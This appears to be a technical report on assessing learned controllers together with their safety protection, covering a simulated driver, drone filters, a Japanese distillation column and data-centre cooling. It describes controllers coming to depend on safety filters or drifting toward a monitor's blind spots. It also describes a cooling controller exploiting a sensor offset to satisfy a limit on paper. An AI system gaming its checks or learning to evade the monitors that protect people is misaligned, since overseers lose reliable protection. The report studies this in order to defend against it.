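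They also point out that a new version of a program is certain to help, whatever the checker does, only if it succeeds wherever the old one did and in some situations where the old one failed. Retraining does not guarantee this. Between the second and third stages of the simulation, the driver's own crash rate rose from 0.60 to 0.72 per km, so it had evidently lost some of its earlier ability.

Popov and Strigini accept that some coverage figures carry over to new conditions. For example, testers can produce faults more quickly in a computer exposed to cosmic rays by using stronger radiation of the same kind. The faults should be of the same types as in normal use, so the measured coverage should hold, as long as the faults do not arrive so fast that they overlap. This reasoning does not apply to bugs that testers plant in software, because there is no physical reason for them to resemble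 the real bugs.

An assessor of a learned controller will often have too few demands. Adding noise to the controller or testing with an early, clumsy version would produce more, but both resemble planted bugs. In the simulation, the first driver produced many crashes and an average coverage of 0.73, well above the 0.58 for the last one.

### What the simulation proves

Terrosi and colleagues present their study as a proof of existence. It shows that better training can make a protected system less safe, so a safety argument cannot assume that this never happens. They state that the study doesn't show how common the effect is in real systems.

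One of their caveats is that the driver was immature. Without the monitor, even the fifth version crashed about once every 2.4 km. This made crashes easy to count, but a mature driver might respond quite differently to more training. They also trained the driver only once. Repeating the training could have shown whether coverage usually falls or fell here by chance.

The fall in coverage is too large to be due to chance. Each traffic condition had 600 trips, and if nearly all of them ended in a crash, chance would shift each coverage figure by only about two percentage points. The increase in crashes with the monitor is less certain. It was 18% in the condition with doubled vehicles, where a rough calculation suggests that chance could typically account for 10%. The average increase over all four conditions was 13%, of which chance could typically account for about 5%.

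Earlier results also suggest caution about the size of the effect. In February 2021, Terrosi and colleagues presented figures that put the monitor's coverage at 0.82 at the second stage and 0.74 at the fifth. Combined with the crash rates published in 2022, those figures would make the two cars equally safe. Nobody appears to have published a replication or rebuttal since.

The second caveat is that the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them, because the researchers did not let it brake until the last two seconds. It raised false alerts in 0.4% to 1% of time steps. At ten steps a second, that averages one every 10 to 25 seconds, although the alerts probably came in clusters. Passengers would not tolerate a car that braked so often. Its owner would have to make the monitor less sensitive, which would probably lower its coverage, or switch it off, as Uber did.

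The replay method also could not show what the driver would have done after avoiding the crash, because each run ended there. This limit matters more for plants than for cars, since a plant's controller may respond to a trip by keeping a heater on or reopening a valve. Recorded commands are adequate up to the trip, but after it the controller should run live in the simulator.

### Testing again after retraining

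Terrosi and colleagues conclude that a learned component and its safety monitor need a joint quantitative assessment every time the learned component changes. They acknowledge that this takes much more work than assessing the two separately.

A tester needs roughly 200 demands to tell a coverage of 0.99 from one of 0.95. The monitor would be expected to miss about two of them at 0.99 and about ten at 0.95. The heated tank's old controller created 0.11 demands a year, so collecting 200 in operation would take about 1,800 years. Joint assessment after each update therefore has to be done mostly in simulation.

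Once engineers have built a library of disturbances in a simulator, they can easily run the old and new controllers through all of them, each with and without protection. Based on Popov and Strigini's condition, they can look first for scenarios in which only the new controller creates a demand. These deserve close study even if the totals look good. If the new controller creates no additional demands of any kind, the old coverage figure may be out of date, but the plant should not have become less safe.

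This comparison covers only the disturbances in the library. A retrained controller may create new demands in situations that nobody thought to include, just as Uber's design did not account for jaywalkers. Terrosi and colleagues varied the starting conditions randomly, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

### Putting alerts into the reward

A developer might try to make a controller safer by reducing its reward whenever the safety monitor issues an alert or intervenes. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether this would worsen the loss of coverage, but leave the question to later research.

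Training a driver to avoid alerts would probably make its monitor less effective. The driver loses reward for each alert, so it learns to avoid the hazards that the monitor detects, but it gets no signal from the hazards that the monitor misses. In the invented example, a driver that learned to avoid all eight easy demands would still create the two hard ones. Accidents would fall from 1.9 to 1.5, but the monitor's coverage would fall from 0.81 to 0.25. If the driver also drifted towards situations that the monitor misses, because they carry no penalty, a single additional hard demand would raise accidents to 2.25, above the original 1.9.

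Training on alerts therefore makes two systems dependent even though they share no hardware. No experiment seems to have measured how this dependence affects coverage. The nearest evidence comes from safety filters, which check each action a controller proposes and replace a dangerous one with a safe one, usually the closest available. Unlike a trip, which normally stops the process, a filter lets it continue and may intervene many times a minute.

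Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained controllers to fly simulated drones in a figure of eight in five seconds. The drones had to stay inside an area slightly smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path exactly would break the limits. Some controllers trained without a safety filter, while others trained with one and lost reward in proportion to the square of the size of each correction it made. The researchers then tested every controller with the filter on and with it off. The table gives the average return, a score out of 250 for following the path.

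| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Training with the filter gave the best result as long as the filter stayed on. With a light penalty, the controller came to depend on the filter, and performance collapsed when the researchers switched it off. A heavier penalty prevented this collapse. Every version still broke the limits without the filter, though less often with a heavier penalty. Someone who looked only at the returns could conclude that the controller with a penalty weight of 10 no longer needed protection.

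Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reply that a controller's dependence on its safety filter is harmless if the filter always remains active. That is reasonable for a filter in the same software as the controller. But a plant's trips are sometimes out of service for testing, and operators sometimes override them. A controller that had learned to rely on a trip would then behave worst when the protection was missing.

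### Why corrected actions teach so little

A filter can hide how dangerous a proposed action was. Suppose a filter limits the heated tank's inlet valve to 40% open. Requests for 50% and 100% both become 40%, with the same effect on the tank and the same reward, so training does not favor the milder request. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. When developers treat the filter as part of the environment, the controller learns a policy that is safe only while the filter corrects its actions.

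The usual remedy is to make the penalty proportional to the correction, so that a request for 100% receives a larger penalty than a request for 50%. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which controllers trained this way often outperformed those trained with a constant penalty or none.

A simulated trip may make the problem worse. If the trip always works in the simulator and every trip carries the same penalty, training treats a slow overfill and a fast one as equally bad, although the fast one is much more likely to spill on the real tank. Training would teach the controller to place fewer demands on the trip, but not to avoid severe ones.

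Without any penalty, a protective system can end up making most of the control decisions. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that learn both what to do and how long to wait between actions, with a software shield to catch dangerous choices. In one comparison, the researchers fixed the waiting time in advance, and the shield intervened on 80.6% of steps in a pendulum-balancing task. In a plant, the same pattern would raise the demand rate on the protective system far above what its designers had assumed.

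### Filters that work with any controller

Some recent work is more favourable to assessing the controller and the protective system separately. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that safety and performance can be learned separately. The filter keeps the system within a set of safe states whatever the controller proposes. The controller needs no information about the filter and, with enough training, can still perform as well as if it had been trained with the safety limits included. The filter serves the same purpose as a bounding analysis. If it covers every kind of demand completely, a change in the mix of demands does not affect the protection it gives.

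Experiments with learned filters give this some support. In *FAITH* (2026), researchers trained a filter with one controller, then held the filter fixed while training another controller with it. Safety rates in the two test environments were 99.98% and 100%, similar to those of the original pair. When they left the filter out of the controller's training, performance fell and safety got slightly worse. They suggest that the controller then proposed more unsafe actions, which made a good filter harder to learn. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also treats using the same filter in training and operation as critical, because the controller learns to avoid unnecessary overrides.

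These results depend on filters with almost no gaps. The drone filter used a model that closely matched the simulator. The researchers had softened its limits, so drones still broke them in about 0.2% of training steps, but never in the final tests with the filter on. When a filter misses almost no hazards, a controller has little room to drift towards the ones it misses. The experiments therefore show that controllers come to rely on protection and adapt to it, but they could hardly have shown the loss of coverage that Terrosi and colleagues asked about. Testing for that loss would require a monitor with known blind spots, one driver trained with its alerts and one without, and the same paired test for both.

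A trip on a real plant resembles the laser monitor more than the drone filter. It acts at a fixed limit, usually on one measurement, and may act too late if the process is moving quickly. Developers can penalise danger in training without relying on the trip's alerts, because the simulator contains the true liquid level and how fast it is rising. The reward can therefore include a penalty for dangerous states whether or not the trip would detect them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did something similar when they trained drones without a filter and reduced the reward for breaking limits. With the best penalty, the average return was 210.3 with the filter on and 222.2 with it off, so these controllers had not learned to depend on it. However, they broke the limits in 67% of training steps, which would be unacceptable on real equipment.

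## Reinforcement learning on a chemical distillation column

In January 2022 a controller trained by reinforcement learning took over two valves on a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, and it was still in use in 2026. The column purifies butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials, which took over the business from JSR in April 2022, runs the plant. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, supplied the controller. Unlike the controllers for the simulated car and drones, this one is backed up by real operators and safety equipment, so a safety analyst has to estimate how often they will need to intervene.

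### Two valves that operators set by hand

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. Heat turns part of the mixture into vapour, which rises while the remaining liquid runs down, and the substance with the lower boiling point collects towards the top. Butadiene is hard to purify this way because the hydrocarbons mixed with it boil at nearly the same temperature. The Yokkaichi column uses waste heat where possible and steam for the rest of its heating.

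Operators had to keep the liquid level steady while using as little steam as possible. Rain, snow and sudden changes in air temperature kept upsetting the balance, so they adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gave that figure in a 2026 talk. Control Global reported the talk in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

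Much of the process already ran automatically. PID control, the standard method, uses a short formula like the one for the heated tank. Advanced process control (APC) predicts the plant's response with a mathematical model and sends new targets to the PID loops. Yokogawa (2022) says that PID control cannot handle several outside disturbances at once, and that APC works poorly with rapid vaporisation, major changes in raw material and changes in equipment. Yokogawa was promoting an alternative to both, but plant staff also say, in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, that they had tried and failed to automate these valves with the existing systems.

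The new controller uses an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. The algorithm limits how far each round of training can change the controller's behaviour, which helps it learn from relatively few trials. The controller's inputs include the feed to the column, temperature and the amount of product, according to the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries, a Japanese government body for preventing disasters at petroleum complexes. The controller uses its inputs to calculate settings for the two valves, and keeps the level within 5% of its target.

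### From simulator to routine operation

The controller learned on a simulator that engineers built from the plant's design information and operating data. They then checked the controller's behaviour against live data and past records, including periods when problems occurred. For six months it only recommended settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the team went back to training.

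The controller operated the valves itself for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies report that nobody had to take over and that no product fell outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption after almost a year of use, during which outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. The company claims a 40% cut in steam use and the associated CO₂ emissions. A footnote gives the baseline as the steam that operators previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not apply to the whole plant. Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had run for over four years without problems related to the model. All these results are company claims, without independent measurements.

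The accounts also differ on whether the controller stayed the same. The 2023 announcement says that the same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant during a shutdown. Yokogawa's case study says that a new version with "even higher stability" started in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both statements could be true if they refer to different shutdowns. An analyst would need to know whether the controller changed, because four years with one version is stronger evidence than four years split between several.

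Similar work has reached oil refining. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), a trade publication, presents Yokogawa's algorithm as suited to refineries because reinforcement learning "learns via real-time interaction". At Yokkaichi, however, the algorithm learned in a simulator. A controller that kept learning in a live refinery would be much harder to assess, because no version would last long enough to build up a record.

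The ministries' summary describes another project, by the refiner ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks. Their system was to send its settings straight to the plant without an operator's approval. The developers also wanted it to report when the plant had left the range covered by its training. Such reports would help operators decide when to take over, but the accounts of the Yokkaichi controller don't mention this function.

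### What the companies have disclosed about protection

Sakura said that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". The table shows what the two press releases, the case study, the talk and the ministries' summary say about the other barriers. The distributed control system (DCS) is the network of computers that runs the plant's ordinary control loops.

| Safeguard | What the accounts say | What they omit |
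|---|---|---|
| Limits on the controller's output | Rules keep its settings within the range for safe operation | The limits, and which computer enforces them |
| Alarms | The existing DCS alarms stayed active | What sets them off, and how long operators then have |
| Interlocks | The existing interlocks stayed active | What they act on, and whether they share sensors or valves with the controller |
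| Operator takeover | Operators can stop the controller and return to normal DCS operation | How long this takes, and how often it has happened since the trial |
| Emergency shutdown | The plant has "safety instrumentation", and the DCS works alongside emergency shut-off devices | The trip limits, required reliability and test results |

The word "interlock" is ambiguous. Yokogawa's 2022 press release defines it as a mechanism that prevents equipment from starting until certain conditions are met. Unlike a trip, such a mechanism does not stop a process that is already running out of control. The ministries' full record of the assessment and a set of slides by JSR and Yokogawa (2022), both in Japanese, may contain more detail.

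During the case study's 35-day trial, operators called a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the controller. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could switch it off at any time, but they evidently could not tell whether its unfamiliar actions were clever or wrong, and some wanted permission first. In an emergency, such a call would use up part of the time available to respond.

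### Counting independent layers

Layer of protection analysis considers one cause and one accident, and multiplies the demand rate by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand. A safeguard counts as an independent layer, and enters the calculation, only if it could prevent the accident by itself and would work regardless of what caused the demand or which other layers had failed. Staff must also be able to test or audit it.

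IEC 61511, the international standard for protective systems in process plants, limits how much a safety analysis can rely on an ordinary control system. If the control system causes the demand, the analyst must assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, a limit that HSE also applies. If the control system provides a safeguard, such as an alarm or an automatic cut in the feed, the analyst must assume that it fails at least one time in ten. A control system that causes a demand can provide at most one layer of protection against it, and that layer must be separate from whatever failed.

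Under these rules, the five rows of safeguards in the table for Yokkaichi may amount to only two layers, one in the DCS and one in a separate shutdown system. If the output limits, alarms and interlocks all run in the DCS, they count as one layer at most. Operator takeover does not add another, because operators usually rely on the alarm to know when to act.

The standard also bars ordinary control from using a trip's sensor or valve if failure of that device would create a demand on the trip, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. IEEE 279 had a similar rule for reactors, though it did not apply to the trip at Browns Ferry that shared a pipe with the feedwater controller.

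An invented column shows how much sharing matters. Its controller fails dangerously 0.1 times a year and lets the level rise. Operators fail to respond to the high-level alarm one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in 100:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

Now suppose that a tenth of the controller's failures come from a faulty level sensor that also feeds the alarm. In those cases the alarm stays silent, and only the trip is left:

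(0.09 × 0.1 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 1 × 0.01) = 0.00019

If the trip reads the same sensor, nothing is left:

(0.09 × 0.1 × 0.01) + (0.01 × 1 × 1) ≈ 0.01

The column now has an accident about every 100 years instead of every 10,000, although each device is as reliable as before. Almost all of the total comes from the second term, so making the trip ten times more reliable against its other faults would barely change the accident rate. Giving the trip a separate sensor would bring the rate back down to 0.00019.

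A learned controller makes the shared fraction harder to estimate. A simple level loop depends on one gauge, so an engineer can see at once whether the alarm or trip uses it too. A learned controller may read dozens of sensors, and nobody can tell from its trained parameters how it will respond when a sensor sticks. Developers may also want to give it readings from the trip's own sensors, which are often the best maintained in the plant. An engineer can test the controller in a simulator by freezing or shifting each input in turn and recording which faults drive the column towards its limits. The alarm and the trip should not use any sensor whose faults do this.

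### A failure rate for a learned controller

Plant staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that the reliability of the current model was "100%", which implies a failure rate of zero. An analyst cannot use that rate and would usually estimate one from experience with similar equipment, such as the conventional control loops that plants have run for decades. A learned controller uses the same kinds of sensors and valves as those loops, so it is subject to the same hardware failures, and it also makes errors of its own.

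These errors are systematic. A trained network with fixed weights gives the same output whenever it receives the same inputs, whereas a worn valve may stick at any time, in any weather. If the network mishandles a hailstorm during start-up, it will mishandle every similar hailstorm, and a second copy would fail at the same moment. The controller still has a failure rate in the sense of how often the plant encounters situations that the controller mishandles. This rate also depends on the weather, the feed and the state of the equipment, so it can change when the plant changes, even if the software does not.

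Operating experience gives an upper limit on this rate as long as conditions stay similar. If a system runs for T years without failure, an analyst can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/T a year. The 35-day trial supports a limit of only about 31 failures a year. Four years without a dangerous error would lower the limit to 0.75 a year, and lowering it to 0.1 would take 30 years. Even 0.75 is generous, because it applies only if a single version of the controller ran throughout and errors that operators corrected in time are treated as harmless.

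Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about systems that perform safety functions. Standards rank these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most reliable. Braband and Schäbe require 3 million failure-free hours (about 340 years) to accept a SIL 1 system as proven in use, and 300 million hours for SIL 4. They acknowledge that this much operating time is hard to accumulate and conclude that assessors must analyse the model itself.

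### Budgeting for model error

Under safety standards, engineers normally calculate the rate of random hardware failures and keep it within a budget. For software, they follow strict development methods and then assume that the remaining errors are negligible. Braband, of the rail company Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, argue that this assumption fails for machine learning. A trained model is a statistical fit to data, so engineers can expect some wrong outputs even if the software contains no mistakes. Braband and Schäbe propose allocating part of the random-failure budget to the model.

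They illustrate this with a program that sorts objects into two groups by a single number. The same calculation works for an invented controller that must recognise heavy rainstorms from the drop in air temperature. The drops in such storms follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the controller reacts to any drop larger than z. The chance that it misses a storm is

Φ((z − m) / σ)

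where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With an average drop of 10°C, a standard deviation of 2°C and a threshold of 5.3°C, the controller misses about 1% of storms. If there are ten storms a year and every miss creates a demand, the model contributes 0.1 demands a year.

An analyst could then compare this with the budget. If the column is allowed 0.1 dangerous controller failures a year and the hardware already accounts for 0.06, the model can add at most 0.04, or one missed storm in 250. The proposal usefully gives developers a target and makes them admit that the model will sometimes be wrong.

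The weakness is that the developers have to estimate m and σ from data. If the real standard deviation is 3°C, the controller misses about 6% of storms and creates 0.6 demands a year, 15 times its budget. Testing could reveal this, but showing with 95% confidence that the controller misses fewer than one storm in 250 takes about 750 storms without a miss. It would take 75 years for that many storms to occur at the plant, and a simulator would draw them from the distribution that its designers assumed.

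Braband and Schäbe acknowledge this limit, calling their example academic because it assumes the true model is known. They ask for evidence that the training data represent the conditions of use, and they warn of "black swans", rare events that the data do not contain. A budget can hardly include a figure for such events.

### Giving the controller no credit

The alternative is to rely on protection alone. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) lean this way. They allow no more than SIL 1 to be claimed for a learned component, and say that safety requirements on the component may be unnecessary where a separate system, such as an interlock, keeps the equipment safe whatever the component does. Managers from Yokogawa and JSR who worked on the Yokkaichi project had sat on the committee behind the guidelines.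 The IET likewise recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe.

A layer of protection analysis still needs a failure rate for a controller given "no credit". One option is to assume a deliberately pessimistic rate, such as one dangerous failure a year, which the record at Yokkaichi might barely support. At that rate, the invented column with separate sensors would have 0.001 accidents a year, ten times the original figure. The owner would then need a trip that fails only one time in 1,000, or another independent layer.

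The strictest version assumes that the controller constantly demands the trip. The simple multiplication no longer works, because accidents cannot outnumber the trip's faults. Suppose that the trip's failures come from hidden faults, and that staff test it once a year and repair any faults they find. A fault then stays hidden for half a year on average, so a trip that is out of action 1% of the time develops 0.02 faults a year. Under constant demand each fault leads to an accident, giving 0.02 accidents a year. This figure is an upper bound however often the controller fails, and it gives the alarm no credit. It is also 200 times the original estimate, and few owners of a flammable process would accept it.

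For a controller like the one at Yokkaichi, the pessimistic rate seems easier to defend than a statistical budget. Engineers can use it without knowing the true distribution of storms, and the extra protection it requires comes from trips, which they know how to build and test. A statistical budget is more useful during development, for example to compare two versions of a controller on the same simulated disturbances.

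### What neither figure captures

Both approaches adjust only the controller's failure rate, but a learned controller can also change the factors that rate is multiplied by.

The one-in-ten chance that operators fail to respond correctly to the alarm applies to operators who know the column. At Yokkaichi they used to set the valves every 15 minutes and now mostly watch. After a few years, some operators may never have controlled the column by hand, and they would have to do so for the first time when something had already gone wrong. If they failed to respond correctly three times in ten, the accident rate would triple. Regular practice without the learned controller would help, and would also show how long a takeover takes.

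The trip's figure of one in 100 depends on the level rising no faster than the trip's designers expected. Plant staff say that a person cannot operate both valves at once but that the controller can. The controller saves steam by moving both together, but this could also raise the level faster than any operator did. A bounding simulation of the worst valve positions and movements would show whether the trip still acts in time. None of the accounts mentions such a simulation or describes what the controller does after a trip.

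The layers may also fail together for reasons other than shared equipment. A violent storm could cause the controller to make errors, set off alarms across the plant and keep operators busy elsewhere. Multiplying the layers' average failure probabilities assumes that the other layers are no more likely to fail when the controller does.

Finally, every number applies to one version of the controller. Staff at Yokkaichi were working on a new model that would hold the level within about 2% of its target, and said they could go straight back to the current one if the new one did not work. This is a good safeguard against faults that appear in daily operation. But retraining can also change the mix of demands, as it did for the simulated car. A new controller could keep the level steadier on ordinary days for years before a rare disturbance showed that it was more dangerous than the old one.

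## Reinforcement learning in data-centre cooling

Staff at Yokkaichi may replace their learned controller once every few years, but Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind retrained theirs every day during a trial in two commercial buildings. Nobody can repeat a full joint assessment daily, so engineers need protection that works whatever the controller has learned. The work on cooling shows how to build that protection and what it depends on.

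Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat. In many large data centres, chillers cool water and pumps send it to units that blow cold air towards the servers. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues estimate in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that cooling typically uses 30–40% of a large data centre's energy. Unlike the heated tank's inlet valve, cooling equipment has no safe position to return to, because the servers can overheat if it stops. Operators can shut the servers down first, but this interrupts the services that run on them.

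### From recommendations to direct control

Google began applying machine learning to its data centres in 2014. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that recommended cooling settings. DeepMind trained one group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness, the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid settings that would break an operating limit. In a test at a live data centre, the system cut cooling energy by 40%.

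Data-centre staff decided whether to follow each recommendation, and they told DeepMind that implementing them took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, August 2018) announced that the system now controlled cooling directly at several data centres. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reported that DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman said nobody, to the company's knowledge, had deployed an autonomous industrial control system at this scale before.

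Every five minutes, cloud software collected readings from the data centre and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It discarded settings that broke a limit or whose effects it could not predict confidently, then sent the best remaining combination to the data centre. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%. Google measured the improvement against its own past performance, so changes in equipment or computing load might account for some of it. Gamble and Gao confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety.

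It is not entirely clear whether Google's cooling system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that Google used more than predictive control. A paper by staff of DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane calls its own reinforcement learning algorithm similar to Google's. The distinction matters little for protection, because the controller's behaviour comes from data either way.

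### Trials in two commercial buildings

That later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), reports trials at a university's chiller plant and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, flow, pressure, and the number of chillers, pumps and cooling towers to run. It used rules written by engineers to choose the number of chillers, because that decision affected the plant for hours.

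The facility managers and engineers wrote 59 limits on the settings themselves and 24 on measurements such as water temperature. The controller could always obey the first kind, but it had to predict whether it would obey the second. Every five minutes it went through these steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the 59 limits.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 limited measurements for each combination over the next 15 minutes.
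3. It discarded a combination if the average prediction plus the standard deviation of the ten predictions exceeded a limit. For example, an average of 6.5°C and a standard deviation of 1°C would fail a limit of 7.2°C.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement between the networks.

In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it instead chose a promising but uncertain combination in order to learn from the result.

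To measure savings, the researchers ran the plant with the learned controller and the conventional rules on alternate days. They ignored the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller might still affect the plant. They grouped the other hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers within each group. Over three months at each site, the learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building. This is a better comparison than Google's, especially since Trane had tuned the conventional rules beforehand.

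The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment had little spare capacity. The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so they provide less evidence about the hottest days, when a cooling error would be most dangerous.

### What went wrong in the trials

The conventional rules had kept many settings constant, so the historical data contained little evidence of what happened when those settings changed. Early networks ignored the settings completely but still predicted energy use well from other measurements, so their overall accuracy concealed the problem. The team found it by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. To correct it, the team chose the inputs more carefully and trained the networks only on data from days when the learned controller was in charge. A network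 with this flaw would also be useless for checking limits, because it would predict the same temperature for safe and dangerous settings.

The limits were also hard to specify. Managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but had never needed to express every restriction as a formula. Some restrictions conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action, and others ruled out actions that were routine under the conventional rules. The team had to work with Trane to relax these restrictions.

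Sensors drifted, got stuck at one value or gave physically impossible readings. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team noticed others only when they watched the controller closely or when it went out of service.

In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F (1.1°C) higher than a sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F (7.2°C). The controller learned to exploit this difference by setting the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F at the pipe. Luo and colleagues list this as an improvement, which is correct if the pipe's sensor is accurate. If that sensor reads low, the water is warmer than the limit allows, and any protection that uses the same sensor will not detect the problem.

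### Cooling controllers in 2025 and 2026

Learned cooling control is becoming more common, according to *AI cooling optimization* (2026) by Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators. Uptime warns that published savings are not always comparable and notes that people still cite Google's 2016 figure. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes Google's system as if it were still running but repeats the 2016 savings, so it is weak evidence of what Google uses now. Meta has used AI to adjust airflow since 2021, and its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports 20% less fan energy and 4% less water use in one pilot region.

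Zhan and colleagues give the most detailed recent account of a working system. During 2024 their controller set fan speeds and water valves on air-cooling units in a commercial data centre in China. They trained it on the site's past records, without a simulator. The operator first allowed it to control 4 of 11 units in a room, then 6, then all of them. In more than 2,000 hours of operation it improved cooling efficiency by 14–21%, and the researchers report no breach of any safety limit. Some comparisons lasted only a few hours, and a two-week test compared consecutive fortnights, so the savings are less certain than those of Luo and colleagues.

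The same team compared several methods on a test installation with 22 servers. Two other learned controllers used less energy than some of the other methods but did poorly at keeping the air temperature below the limit. Two thousand hours of good performance by one controller are therefore little evidence of how another will perform, even if both do the same job.

Published evidence is still limited. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, cite surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. Their proposed system tests each action in a detailed simulation of the data centre, replaces unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones, and lets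 an expert approve the result or choose a conservative alternative. They report energy savings of up to 4.09%, measured only in the simulation.

### Safeguards around the controllers

Google's system and the one in the commercial buildings had similar safeguards:

| Safeguard | Google's data centres | Commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions | Operators' limits, checked in the cloud; no low-confidence actions | 59 limits on settings and 24 on measurements |
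| Local checks | The local control system checks each instruction against its own limits | The building management system checks each action and can change it |
| Fallback | Automatic transfer to a neutral state after a violation; conventional rules as backup | Conventional rules take over after a serious violation or if no action is permitted |
| Operator exit | Operators can override the system or leave AI control at any time | Either company can disable the controller; Trane must switch it back on by hand |

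Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms, including continuous monitoring, constant communication between the cloud and the data centre, and a smooth transfer when the system falls back.

Neither account states whether the local checks use different sensors from the controller. The automatic fallbacks also act only after a limit is crossed. This is acceptable if the limit concerns comfort or is well below the temperature that damages equipment, but it is too late if the plant must never cross the limit.

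### The Simplex arrangement

Run-time assurance is protection that watches a controller during operation and intervenes when necessary. It relies less on evidence about the controller gathered in advance. Its best-known form, the Simplex arrangement, has three parts:

- The learned controller normally runs the plant.
- A simpler backup controller, which engineers can analyse thoroughly, stands ready to take over.
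- A switch monitors the plant and transfers control to the backup according to a fixed rule.

The division resembles the one Littlewood and Rushby analysed, but the Simplex backup keeps the process running instead of stopping it, which suits cooling.

To set the switching rule, engineers first work out the recoverable states, which are those from which the backup can keep the plant within its limits. At each check, the switch must transfer control to the backup if the learned controller could take the plant out of these states before the next check. The rule places no other restriction on the learned controller.

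Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard, offer a template for arguing that such a monitor makes a system with machine learning safe enough. The template has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. In a data centre, these could watch for unusual weather, faulty sensors and excessive temperatures. Engineers using the template also look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim in the safety argument might not hold. For example, they could challenge the claim that the guards together cover all the dangers.

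### A bounding analysis for a server room

An engineer can set the switching temperature by bounding analysis. Suppose that the air in an invented server room must stay below 32°C. The backup needs eight minutes to restore cooling, and the controller's worst action raises the temperature by 0.5°C a minute. During those eight minutes the room warms by 4°C, so control must pass to the backup by 28°C:

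switching temperature = limit − worst rate of rise × time to restore cooling

Now suppose the controller can also stop a second chiller, and that with both stopped the temperature rises by 1°C a minute. The room warms by 8°C before the backup restores cooling, so the threshold must fall to 24°C. An engineer who overlooked the second chiller would keep the threshold at 28°C, and the room could reach 36°C.

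These figures assume that the switch monitors the temperature continuously. If it checks only every five minutes, as often as the controllers in the trials acted, the temperature can rise for 13 minutes in all, and the thresholds fall to 25.5°C and 19°C. Any error in the temperature sensor lowers them further.

### When the particular controller no longer matters

The calculation contains nothing about how the controller was trained. Engineers could retrain it daily without recalculating the threshold, provided that four conditions hold:

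1. **The measurements are correct.** A temperature sensor stuck at 25°C would keep the switch from ever acting. Several separate sensors help, as long as the controller cannot disturb them all, for instance by directing cold air at them.
2. **The list of what the controller can move is complete.** It must include indirect routes, such as a setting that makes another automatic system stop a pump.
3. **The backup works, and works in time, from any state in which the controller might leave the plant.** If the controller has stopped the pumps and the backup needs 12 minutes to restart them, the threshold must fall from 28°C to 26°C. Some plants also restrict how often a chiller may stop and start. In the commercial buildings the interval was two hours, and a similar rule here would have to exempt the backup.
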